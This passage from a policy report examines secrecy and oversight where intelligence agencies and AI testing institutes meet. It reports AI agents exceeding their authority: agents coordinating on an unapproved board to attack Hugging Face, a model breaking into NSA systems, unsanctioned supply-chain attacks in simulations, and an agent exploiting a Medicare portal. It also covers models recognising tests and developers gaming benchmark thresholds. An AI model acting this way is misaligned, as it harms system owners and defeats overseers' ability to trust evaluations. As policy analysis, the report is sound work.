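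The NCSC was less open in a later episode. In October 2024 it advised lawyers to use Apple's strongest encryption for online backups. Early in 2025 the government reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to data encrypted this way. In March TechCrunch reported that the advice had disappeared from the NCSC's website. The NCSC may have removed it because Apple had stopped offering the feature to new British users. But lawyers couldn't tell whether a security judgment or a surveillance policy had changed, and they couldn't ask the NCSC under the Freedom of Information Act, which doesn't cover it.

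### Who decides whether to keep a software flaw

In November 2018 GCHQ published an outline of how it decides whether to report a flaw to the manufacturer or keep it for spying. It starts from the presumption that it will report the flaw. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, considers how useful the flaw is for intelligence, how much danger it poses to British users, and whether anyone could fix it. Harder cases go to a board that can include other departments. The NCSC's chief executive chairs a committee that oversees the process, and the most contentious cases can go to GCHQ's director and the foreign secretary. Officials reconsider each flaw they keep at least once a year.

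The British panel's chair comes from the defensive side, which is a real safeguard, though the chair still works for GCHQ. A senior judge, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, reviews how the process works. Some flaws are exempt, including those an ally has already assessed and shared with Britain, so a flaw the NSA decided to keep secret could bypass the panel.

The NCSC has disclosed serious software flaws. In 2019 it told Microsoft about BlueKeep, which could have let malware spread between older Windows computers without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft considered the flaw dangerous enough to patch versions of Windows it had stopped supporting.

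The NSA provides the secretariat for the American equivalent, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The US government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had first considered in earlier years, according to an official report that Senator Ron Wyden released in 2025. Neither country publishes how many flaws it keeps secret, so outsiders can't calculate what share it discloses.

Keeping a software flaw secret can do great harm if somebody steals the tool that exploits it. The NSA used one Windows flaw for more than five years, according to The Washington Post, and told Microsoft only after learning that its attack tool might have been stolen. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. In May, the WannaCry attack used the tool to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts. Many victims had not installed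 the patch, so the NSA was not the only one at fault. But they would have had years to install it, instead of two months, if the agency had reported the flaw when it found it.

### Fusion centers for counter-terrorism

After the attacks of September 2001, American states and cities set up more than 70 fusion centers, offices where police and federal staff share and analyse intelligence about terrorism and other crimes. A Senate subcommittee investigated them for two years and reported in October 2012. Its staff examined over a year's worth of reports that officials had drafted at the centers, and found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot. Many had nothing to do with terrorism. Reviewers at the Department of Homeland Security had stopped dozens of drafts over privacy or civil liberties concerns, including one about a motorcycle club's leaflet telling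 members how to behave when stopped by police. The department then kept cancelled drafts for a year or more, apparently in violation of the Privacy Act. It could only estimate what it had spent on the centers, at between $289 million and $1.4 billion. The department called the investigation out of date and misleading, and objected that the staff had judged the centers by one kind of report while ignoring their help with other agencies' cases. Senator Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the full committee, also rejected the conclusion that the centers contributed little. These objections are partly persuasive about usefulness, since a center can help an investigation that began elsewhere, but they do less to answer the civil liberties concerns, many of which came from the department's own reviewers.

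### The pause on cryptography research

The conflict behind Dual_EC, between an agency that protects codes and one that breaks them, extended to AI companies in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks that the company's researchers had found using Mythos. The attacks were on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a reduced version of AES, a widely used encryption method. They threatened no system in use, and Anthropic published them.

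Later findings stayed secret. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the agency also wanted any further work left to a small team that coordinated closely with it.

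The request predated the news coverage. A Reuters story, which Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites unnamed sources who said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had almost stopped in November. VandeHei says it is unclear whether every company complied.

In a public warning on 2 December, the NSA, the White House cyber office and CISA acknowledged that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which uses different mathematics and is meant to withstand quantum computers.

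OpenAI and Anthropic gave their own account in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some encryption that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The statement doesn't mention a request from the NSA or a pause. It does cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which suggests that the companies had reservations.

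Reuters reports that the NSA is now considering stricter rules. People in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might get a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. A first look would give the NSA a chance to use a discovery before anyone fixes the weakness, as it has when it finds a Windows flaw itself. It is unclear whether the equities process would apply to a mathematical weakness that a company had found.

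There is a good case for some secrecy, because replacing the internet's encryption takes years and a published attack could expose bank transfers and medical records in the meantime. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees such findings, and called encryption "a little bit of special case". But Christopher Soghoian, a security researcher, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when Chinese models were only 90 days behind by some estimates. Foreign cryptographers at American companies could also lose access to their own results.

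NIST, which is responsible for civilian encryption standards, has played a minor public role. It did not sign the statement of 2 December. The following evening, NIST (2026) posted a short notice expressing confidence in its post-quantum standards and promising a faster timetable for retiring older ones. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the notice names no affected algorithm and doesn't seem to address the secret findings. He argues that NIST should speak for the government on this subject, and that independent cryptographers should get briefings and be free to discuss them.

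The silence is more damaging because of Dual_EC. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him of a break in P-256, an elliptic curve widely used on the internet. (Cryptographers call a method broken if an attack works better than it should, even if it is still impractical.) The NSA generated that curve in the 1990s. In 2014 the VCAT reviewers asked whether such curves might have a hidden weakness. NIST knew of none but couldn't say how many candidates the NSA had tried before choosing one. If the reported weakness affects only the NSA's curves, there would be serious reason to suspect the agency of planting it, but not if it affects elliptic curves in general. Either way, the NSA might have known about it for years, and people without access to classified information can't find out.

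### How far the cases apply to AI institutes

| Case | Who decided | What was secret | How harm came to light | Was it corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual_EC | NIST, deferring to the NSA | How the NSA chose the constants | Researchers' warnings, then a leak | Yes, seven to nine years after publication |
| NCSC and software flaws | GCHQ, with the NCSC chairing | Which flaws it keeps, and how many | No public case of harm from a flaw GCHQ kept | Unknown |
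| Fusion centers | State and local officials, with federal staff and money | Draft reports about people | A Senate investigation | Partly; reviewers stopped many drafts, but the department kept copies |
| Cryptography pause | The NSA asked, and companies reportedly agreed | The weaknesses and the terms of the request | Press reports; any harm is still uncertain | Too early to tell |

Dual_EC is the closest precedent for CAISI because it involved the same parent body, NIST, the same agency, the NSA, and civilian staff who knew less than their partners. An institute that can't check the NSA's judgment of a model's hacking ability would have to trust it, as NIST did. The harm would differ, though, because companies built NIST's algorithm into their products, whereas an institute mostly produces test results. Bad influence would therefore be more likely to lead to a misleading or missing warning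 than to a back door. The harm might also last longer. Shumow and Ferguson could expose the problem in Dual_EC because the standard was public, but outsiders can't inspect the classified benchmark that the NSA uses under Executive Order 14409.

The NCSC shows that an intelligence agency can run a useful public service, but its task is easier than an AI institute's would be. Almost everyone in Britain wants fewer phishing emails, while people disagree much more about which AI risks matter and how much caution they justify. GCHQ would also be a customer for some of the models the institute tested. If Britain's AI institute became part of GCHQ, it would become exempt from freedom of information requests.

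The fusion centers are the weakest comparison, because their staff wrote reports about people, whereas an institute's staff test models. The comparison would become relevant if an institute began to receive safety alerts about named users. Its staff would then be tempted, as fusion center staff were, to pass on weak suspicions in case one proved important, and it might take an investigation with access to the files to find out how often they did.

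The cryptography pause involves AI companies directly, and they told both CAISI and the NSA about their progress. What CAISI did with the information is not public, so it is unclear whether CAISI restrained the NSA, supported it or stood aside. The episode also doesn't show that the NSA could halt research on other dangers as easily, since code-breaking is the agency's own field.

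## Secrecy and democratic oversight of AI risk work

Some of the secrecy around the cryptography pause is reasonable. But many people, from senators to reporters, take part in oversight, and secrecy makes the job harder for some of them and nearly impossible for others.

### What classification takes from each overseer

Officials classify information when they judge that its release would damage national security. People then normally need a security clearance and a work-related reason to read it, and leaking it can be a crime.

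Members of Congress can learn more about secret work than most people because their office allows them to read classified information, though their staff need clearances. The law also requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Members can sometimes pass on what they learn, as Warner did when describing how Mythos broke into the NSA's systems.

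Legislators who oversee intelligence agencies often can't disclose what they learn in classified briefings. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was false but couldn't say so, and the public found out only when Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents three months later.

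Classification can also move oversight of a subject from one committee to another. The science and commerce committees that oversee NIST don't automatically receive the briefings that the intelligence committees get. The intelligence committees might not be told everything either, because judging that a company's model is good at hacking may not count as an intelligence activity.

Testifying for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Matthew Guariglia told a House subcommittee that excessive secrecy, through overclassification and too much protection for companies' commercial information, thwarts congressional oversight (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, 2026). But Congress has also been slow to use powers that secrecy doesn't affect. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes Congress as "missing in action", although only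 Congress could create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models.

Judges can read classified evidence in private, as those on the surveillance court routinely do. The government can ask a court to exclude evidence as a state secret, which sometimes ends the case. Many cases fail before that point because people can sue only if they show that the government has harmed them or is about to. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 brought by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they couldn't show this. Someone whose chat had passed from an AI institute to an agency would face the same difficulty. A company, however, usually knows when the government has acted against it, as Anthropic did, and can go to court.

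Auditors and inspectors can see more than the public, but they have less independence than judges. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has staff with security clearances, but it can't sue for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. The NSA's inspector general can read the agency's classified material, reports to Congress and publishes unclassified summaries. But a president can remove inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's.

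The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has a similar weakness. The board has five seats, and its members have access to classified programmes and can report on them publicly. In 2014 it found that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records lacked a sound legal basis and had made no concrete difference to any counter-terrorism investigation the board examined. In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, including Edward Felten, who had reviewed the Dual_EC case for NIST. That left one member, too few for the board to open an investigation. Even a full board might be unable to examine AI model testing, because its remit is counter-terrorism.

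The American Freedom of Information Act covers both NIST and the NSA, so the public can still request records if the two are linked, but a refusal becomes more likely. The Act exempts classified records, and a 1959 law lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its activities, classified or not. A developer can also object that a test report contains confidential business information. Requesters can sue, and a judge can order an agency to release whatever the exemptions don't cover.

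The government can seldom stop an American newspaper from printing a secret, but it can prosecute the person who leaked it. Reporters therefore rely on sources they can't name, and readers can't judge how much those sources knew. Much of what the public knows about the government's testing of AI models comes from reporting based on anonymous sources.

Secrecy probably hurts outside scientists most, because they can't check a result without seeing how somebody obtained it. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by a group that campaigns against authoritarian government, describes a case in which outsiders had the evidence they needed. OpenAI invited two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. From about 1,300 transcripts, they found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unapproved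 message board and that some 700 had joined the attack. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own 37-page report. The arrangement depended on OpenAI's goodwill, but it produced a detailed public account within about six weeks. Nobody outside government can investigate a classified test and publish the results in this way.

### The review rules that officials did not classify

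Executive Order 14409 classifies the NSA's benchmark and threshold but not the review framework, which the White House has nonetheless declined to publish. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official explaining that, although some things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Companies have seen more of the framework than the public has. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies also attended a meeting about it on 4 August. According to Axios, officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies are working largely from memory. People briefed on the meeting told Axios that the framework covers closed models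 with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. If they remembered correctly, even a company that attended might not know whether its next model is covered.

The White House had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported in October that Democrats were still pressing the administration for answers. A week later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asked whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to Britain's AI institute because it tests American models.

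Protect Democracy requested the framework from four federal bodies on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. It asked for the unclassified rules, the names of the participants, the legal basis, and the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get a model early, but not for the benchmark or the threshold. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says advanced models should undergo rigorous testing, so the group objects to the secrecy, not to the testing.

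The complaint argues that when rules are unpublished, Congress can't examine a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, a court can't review a decision it can't identify, and a company that officials leave out can't find out why. These are one side's allegations, but the complaint gives a good example in GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order called for. The White House launched it in July with a short press release that named no participating company. The clearinghouse appears to depend on a law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. That law was due to expire on 30 September, and Protect Democracy pointed out that Congress would have to decide whether to extend the protection without knowing how the clearinghouse worked.

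Unclassified secrecy of this kind can be harder to challenge than classification, which at least has rules. The 2009 presidential order on classification forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, and it lets people request a review. An official who declines to publish an unclassified document doesn't have to claim that its release would harm anyone. The main remedy is a freedom of information request, and the lawsuit shows how slow that can be. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, so the government may have reviewed several before a court rules.

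### The instruction that CAISI stop publishing

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources. The officials, who included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, were worried that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The pause applied only to public reports, and CAISI was to go on testing models and working with other agencies.

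Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, which Senator Budd's office (2026) released four days later. Budd praised the NSA's "world-class" expertise in cybersecurity and wanted it to work with CAISI, but he also asked the White House to let CAISI, the civilian partner, publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI had used its reports on Chinese models to warn businesses about security flaws.

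Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, took a harsher view in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026). Hickok called the instruction censorship and saw it as a sign that the order's secrecy was already spreading. Hickok's main complaint is that the order itself doesn't require unclassified summaries for Congress, gives the GAO no role, and offers the public no way to obtain the benchmark's criteria or results. By contrast, when the government assesses medicines, vehicles or building projects, it usually publishes some of its criteria, invites comments, or keeps records that courts and journalists can later examine.

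An order that doesn't mention auditors leaves their existing powers in place. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can still open an inquiry if Congress asks, and people can still file records requests. But the GAO would have to know what to ask about, whereas with a regular report Congress would learn about problems nobody had thought to look for.

CAISI's publications since June show how far the instruction held. The table includes its earlier reports on particular models for comparison.

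| Date | What appeared | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Evaluation of DeepSeek's models | Chinese models |
| After 6 November 2025 | Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking | Chinese model |
| 1 May 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chinese model |
| 9 June 2026 | *The Wall Street Journal reports the instruction* | |
| 17 July 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Chinese model |
| 23 July 2026, updated 12 August | Assessment of Kimi K3, with the British institute | Chinese model |
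| Between mid-August and October 2026 | Item on GLM-5.3 | Chinese model |
| October 2026 | Practices for handling incidents during training and testing | General guidance |
| 28 October 2026 | DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI | About 30 advanced models |
| 24 November 2026 | Draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people with a task | General guidance |

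CAISI's silence on particular models was short. CAISI (2026) released its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, on 17 July, less than six weeks after the Journal's report and before the August deadline for the framework. Either officials lifted the pause early, or it never applied to Chinese models. The government has published neither the instruction nor any notice ending it. The most recent publication, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is a draft open for public comment until 22 February 2027. Hickok feared that CAISI's public work would stop, but so far it has continued.

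But CAISI's reports on individual models have all been about Chinese ones. The most recent test of a specific American model in NIST's list of CAISI news was done jointly with the British institute, before CAISI was renamed in 2025. So the June instruction did not create the gap in reporting on American models, which was already more than a year old.

There are innocent explanations. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and test it without Z.ai's permission, whereas American developers give CAISI access to unreleased models under agreements that don't provide for publication. NIST's list of CAISI's tasks doesn't require the center to publish its evaluations either. Still, the British institute promptly published a report on Mythos, which shows that an institute can publish findings about a powerful American system.

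UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with American models that its text doesn't name. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached step 28.5. In another test, the leading models took full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 never did. American readers, such as a hospital choosing between two American products, learn that some American models are much better at hacking than Kimi K3, but not which ones.

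### What Memorandum 11 replaced

Even overseers who can see what an agency is doing need rules to judge it by. President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, issued in October 2024, came with a public framework for the use of AI in national security. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the framework banned some uses, identified "high-impact" uses that needed closer scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. For example, it forbade agencies to track people solely because they had exercised rights such as free speech. But agencies could waive some of the minimum practices, and nobody could sue to enforce them.

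Trump replaced the Biden memorandum on 5 June 2026 with NSPM-11, which has no comparable framework. EPIC says it pays "lip service" to civil liberties because it tells agencies to respect the law without explaining how. EPIC also objects to its reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", since the Constitution protects many noncitizens.

*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, is more favorable. In it, Michael Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, sees "more continuity than change", chiefly because both memoranda hold human commanders responsible for how they use AI. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, points out that NSPM-11 still requires agencies to test systems before using them, monitor them, and be able to shut them off. There is continuity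 in the NSA's role too, since Biden's memorandum had already told the agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability.

Nguyen identifies one large change. Biden's approach sent the testing of advanced models through NIST, while NSPM-11 has national security agencies build their own ways to check the systems they buy. Accountability then runs through the agency's leaders to the president. That may work well when a commander's drone misidentifies a target, because the commander's superiors want to know, but it is less reassuring when the superiors approved the conduct in question.

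Suppose an intelligence agency wants to use a model to rank protesters by how dangerous they seem. Under the Biden framework, an inspector could have checked the plan against a list of banned uses and, if it counted as high-impact, asked for the required risk assessment. Under NSPM-11, unless the agency has kept rules of its own, the inspector can ask only whether the plan is lawful, and the agency's lawyers may already have answered that in a classified opinion. EPIC is therefore more persuasive on oversight, even if Horowitz is right that much military AI policy has stayed the same.

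Horowitz also doubts that people will trust this White House to enforce its own rules. Nguyen wants Congress to write the testing requirements and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law, so that the executive doesn't decide alone what counts as unlawful.

### The British exemption for security bodies

Britain's AI institute would no longer have to answer freedom of information requests if it moved into GCHQ. Even if it didn't move, it could become much less open because of section 23 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000.

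Section 23 exempts information held by any public body if one of the listed security bodies supplied it, directly or indirectly, or if it relates to one of them. The list includes MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, which the NCSC is part of. The exemption is absolute, so officials don't have to weigh the public interest in releasing the information or show that release would cause harm. They can often refuse even to confirm that they hold it. Section 24, the Act's general exemption for national security, does require them to weigh the public interest. A minister can certify that section 23 applies, though the requester can appeal to a tribunal.

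Imagine that a journalist asks for four documents about the institute's work:

1. The institute's own results from testing a chatbot's knowledge of anthrax. Section 23 doesn't apply, although the department might cite another exemption.
2. A set of hacking questions that the NCSC wrote for the institute. GCHQ supplied them, so they are exempt.
3. A note of how many GCHQ staff work at the institute. It relates to GCHQ, so the department would probably refuse, even if the number could help no enemy.
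4. A report that mixes the institute's results with GCHQ's analysis. The department should release any part that it can separate, but little may remain if GCHQ's contributions run through every page.

As a link grows closer, more of an institute's files resemble the fourth document. A seconded GCHQ analyst who helps write most of the reports could bring much of the institute's work within section 23, even though no minister has decided to make it secret. In a fused body, nearly everything might qualify. Tribunals have set some limits by ruling that not every remote connection with an agency is enough. The exemption doesn't stop the institute from publishing its results, but the public can no longer require it to.

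The House of Commons science committee can question the institute in public. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can question GCHQ in private, but the prime minister can require it to remove sensitive material from its reports. Joint work by the institute and GCHQ could escape proper scrutiny if the science committee lacks access to secret material and the Intelligence and Security Committee lacks time to examine it.

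The law also exempts the agencies from some of the rules that overseers would otherwise enforce. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published on 3 November 2026, found that British agencies can avoid some safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act has serious gaps in how it covers AI. The report recommends stronger safeguards and bans on some uses, especially in automated decision-making. The agencies must still comply with the Human Rights Act, and people can take complaints to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, though the tribunal may hear evidence in their absence.

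Privacy International's findings about the law are firmer than its findings about how the agencies use AI. For the latter, its researchers relied on limited public information, including leaked documents, procurement notices and officials' speeches, and on what agencies in other countries do. They conclude that the agencies are "likely" using AI to summarise and translate material, profile people and analyse their feelings. Its companion article adds that this happens almost entirely in secret. The conclusion is plausible, but outsiders can't tell how often the agencies use these tools or how many mistakes they make.

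### How much does the defence of secrecy justify?

The main argument for classifying the NSA's benchmark is that a published test would show adversaries what the government can detect. It goes like this:

1. A hacking benchmark is a collection of tasks, and the tasks reveal which methods of attack the testers look for.
2. A hostile government that read them could work out which methods the testers had missed.
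3. It could then develop attacks that use those methods, while the testers went on rating dangerous models as safe.

Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts that classification prevents this. A second reason to keep test questions private is that they could otherwise end up in the text developers use to train models. A model trained on the questions may score well without having the skill they test.

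Both reasons apply much more to the questions than to the results. DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale AI keeps the data private so that models can't learn the answers, but it published the overall findings. Models got about half the questions right, the best got about 67%, and they usually answered even after recognising that a question could be dangerous. These results show that the models' safeguards are weak without helping anyone make a weapon.

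Some tests can be entirely public. The 41 tasks on which Kimi K3 failed to take full control come from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. CAISI and the British institute reported overall scores of 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. The NSA's benchmark may well contain unrepaired flaws or techniques the agency uses for spying. If so, the case for keeping it secret is much stronger.

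Whether to keep the threshold secret is a harder question. A developer that knew the threshold was 60% could train its model to score 59%. However, the order lets the government share the threshold with developers "as appropriate", so those best able to cheat may still know it. Secrecy would still keep the threshold from foreign governments.

Even an announcement about a single model can help reveal the threshold for coverage. Suppose three models have public scores of 40%, 55% and 70% on a similar test, and the NSA announces that only the third is a covered frontier model. Anyone can infer that the threshold lies between 55% and 70%. Officials sometimes defend wider secrecy by arguing that an adversary can combine details that are harmless separately, and that concern would be reasonable here. But a yearly total of covered models, without names or scores, would reveal far less about the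 threshold and would still let Congress see whether the number was growing.

| Information | Would publication help an adversary? |
|---|---|
| Test questions, unrepaired flaws and secret techniques | Yes, often seriously |
| The exact threshold | Probably |
| A named model's results | Sometimes, especially before the developer has fixed a fault |
| Names of the trusted partners | Somewhat, since thieves would know which companies hold a powerful model |
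| Criteria for choosing those partners | Hardly |
| Yearly numbers of models reviewed and covered | Hardly |
| Legal basis, deadlines and who makes the decision | No |

The first two rows describe what Executive Order 14409 classifies. The last three describe much of what Protect Democracy had to sue for, and what a legislator or judge would most need to tell whether officials were treating companies fairly. A government might have other reasons for keeping these things private, such as wanting to revise the rules without criticism or to spare companies embarrassment, but those reasons are unrelated to what an adversary could learn from a benchmark. The White House official who defended not publishing the framework did not suggest that releasing it would endanger anyone.

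## The argument that crisis response needs close ties

Supporters of close links can accept much of the criticism of secrecy and still argue that a government without such links would fail in an emergency. Their case has four premises:

1. A serious AI incident could move faster than ordinary government.
2. Only intelligence agencies would hold some of the facts that responders need.
3. An institute's staff couldn't use those facts without security clearances and secure places to work.
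4. Nobody can improvise trust and procedures during an emergency.

If all four premises are true, a government should set up the link before a crisis. But they don't establish how close the link should be. A few cleared staff and a list of telephone numbers might be enough, and they would threaten civil liberties far less than a shared database would.

### How fast could an incident move?

The best evidence of the need for speed comes from hacking. In April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, Britain's security minister warned in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Jarvis, 2026) that new models could find and exploit software flaws at a speed and scale that would have been impossible a year earlier. The AI Security Institute had found Mythos substantially more capable of cyberattacks than any model it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter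 to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). Mythos also reportedly broke into the NSA's classified systems.

On 12 October the British government announced that the institute and the NCSC were working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that a major one could unfold "quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are used to, and that Britain will need new expertise to deal with it.

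The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs on 30 November that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC that month than in the previous six months combined (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He gave no totals, and some of the rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though the investigation continues.

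Burnham was responding partly to *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which the institute's directors had written the day before. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. When the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected in 85% of runs that it was being tested.

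A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, so governments may discover some dangers only when something goes wrong. That makes it more urgent to prepare for incidents. But neither the passages Burnham read out nor those Faisal quotes mention intelligence agencies. They support the first premise but do not address the other three.

The incidents of 2026 also show that detection is a problem, as well as speed. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that OpenAI didn't notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face until well after the threat was over and the FBI already knew about it. The attack lasted for days, which is enough time for a government to act if somebody realises what is happening.

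### What the agencies know, and who could use it

An intelligence agency may be able to read the messages of foreign hackers planning an attack, or learn that a foreign laboratory is running a stolen model. A developer's records would show neither. But when the cause is an accident, most of the important facts are in the records of the developer and the victim. Two outside research groups reconstructed much of the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI's transcripts.

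A civilian institute can also discover a lot by itself. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model in simulated hacking exercises with its cyber filters switched off. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model went beyond its instructions more often than two earlier OpenAI models had. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. The institute published this warning in September, so ministers preparing for an agent that spreads through software could use it without security clearance.

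So the second premise is true of some incidents and not others, but in the first few hours nobody may know which kind they are facing. A break-in by an AI agent that escaped from a test can look much like a break-in by one sent by a hostile state. An intelligence agency can compare the technical traces with what it knows about foreign groups, which is a good reason to consult it early, even if the incident turns out to be an accident.

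The third premise is largely a matter of law. An agency can't show a classified report to an uncleared tester, and vetting usually takes months. But the agency can often write a version that leaves out the source. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's counterpart to the NSA, published advice about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had disclosed the attack only three days earlier, according to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*.

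An institute also doesn't need security clearances for all its staff. Suppose one cleared tester learns from a secret report that a hostile group is using a certain model to attack water companies. That tester can ask uncleared colleagues to test what the model can do to industrial control systems, without explaining why. The colleagues can do this work, although they can't judge whether the request deserves priority.

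The fourth premise has the widest support. For example, on 20 October the NSA, CAISI, CISA and other agencies published guidance on incidents during AI training and testing, such as an agent moving sensitive data somewhere it shouldn't be. According to the NSA (2026), the guidance's ten practices should help organisations plan for, recognise, prioritise, contain and report these incidents.

Officials and companies waste less time in an emergency if they have already agreed on what counts as one. The guidance therefore supports the fourth premise, but it also shows that agencies can agree on procedures in public, without exchanging personal data.

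Written procedures need practice too. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants the government to test its readiness regularly with leading AI companies, according to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*. An exercise can use invented names and fake logs and still show whether the person who has to approve a shutdown can be reached at night.

### Would intelligence ties have shortened two real delays?

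On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model researching Australian healthcare costs got into parts of the Medicare statistics portal that the government says were not public. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) explains that the model, without an account or password, found a way to make the server run instructions sent through its public reporting interface.

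The government says the model reached both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). OpenAI says these were aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, says the model also wrote files to an internal server, which OpenAI's published account doesn't confirm. Both the government and OpenAI say there is no evidence that the model reached patients' records (Novaknown, *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later*, 2026). The model may also have compromised three other government systems (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026).

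Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to tell the government (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*). Bot Mutiny's timeline shows how that time was spent.

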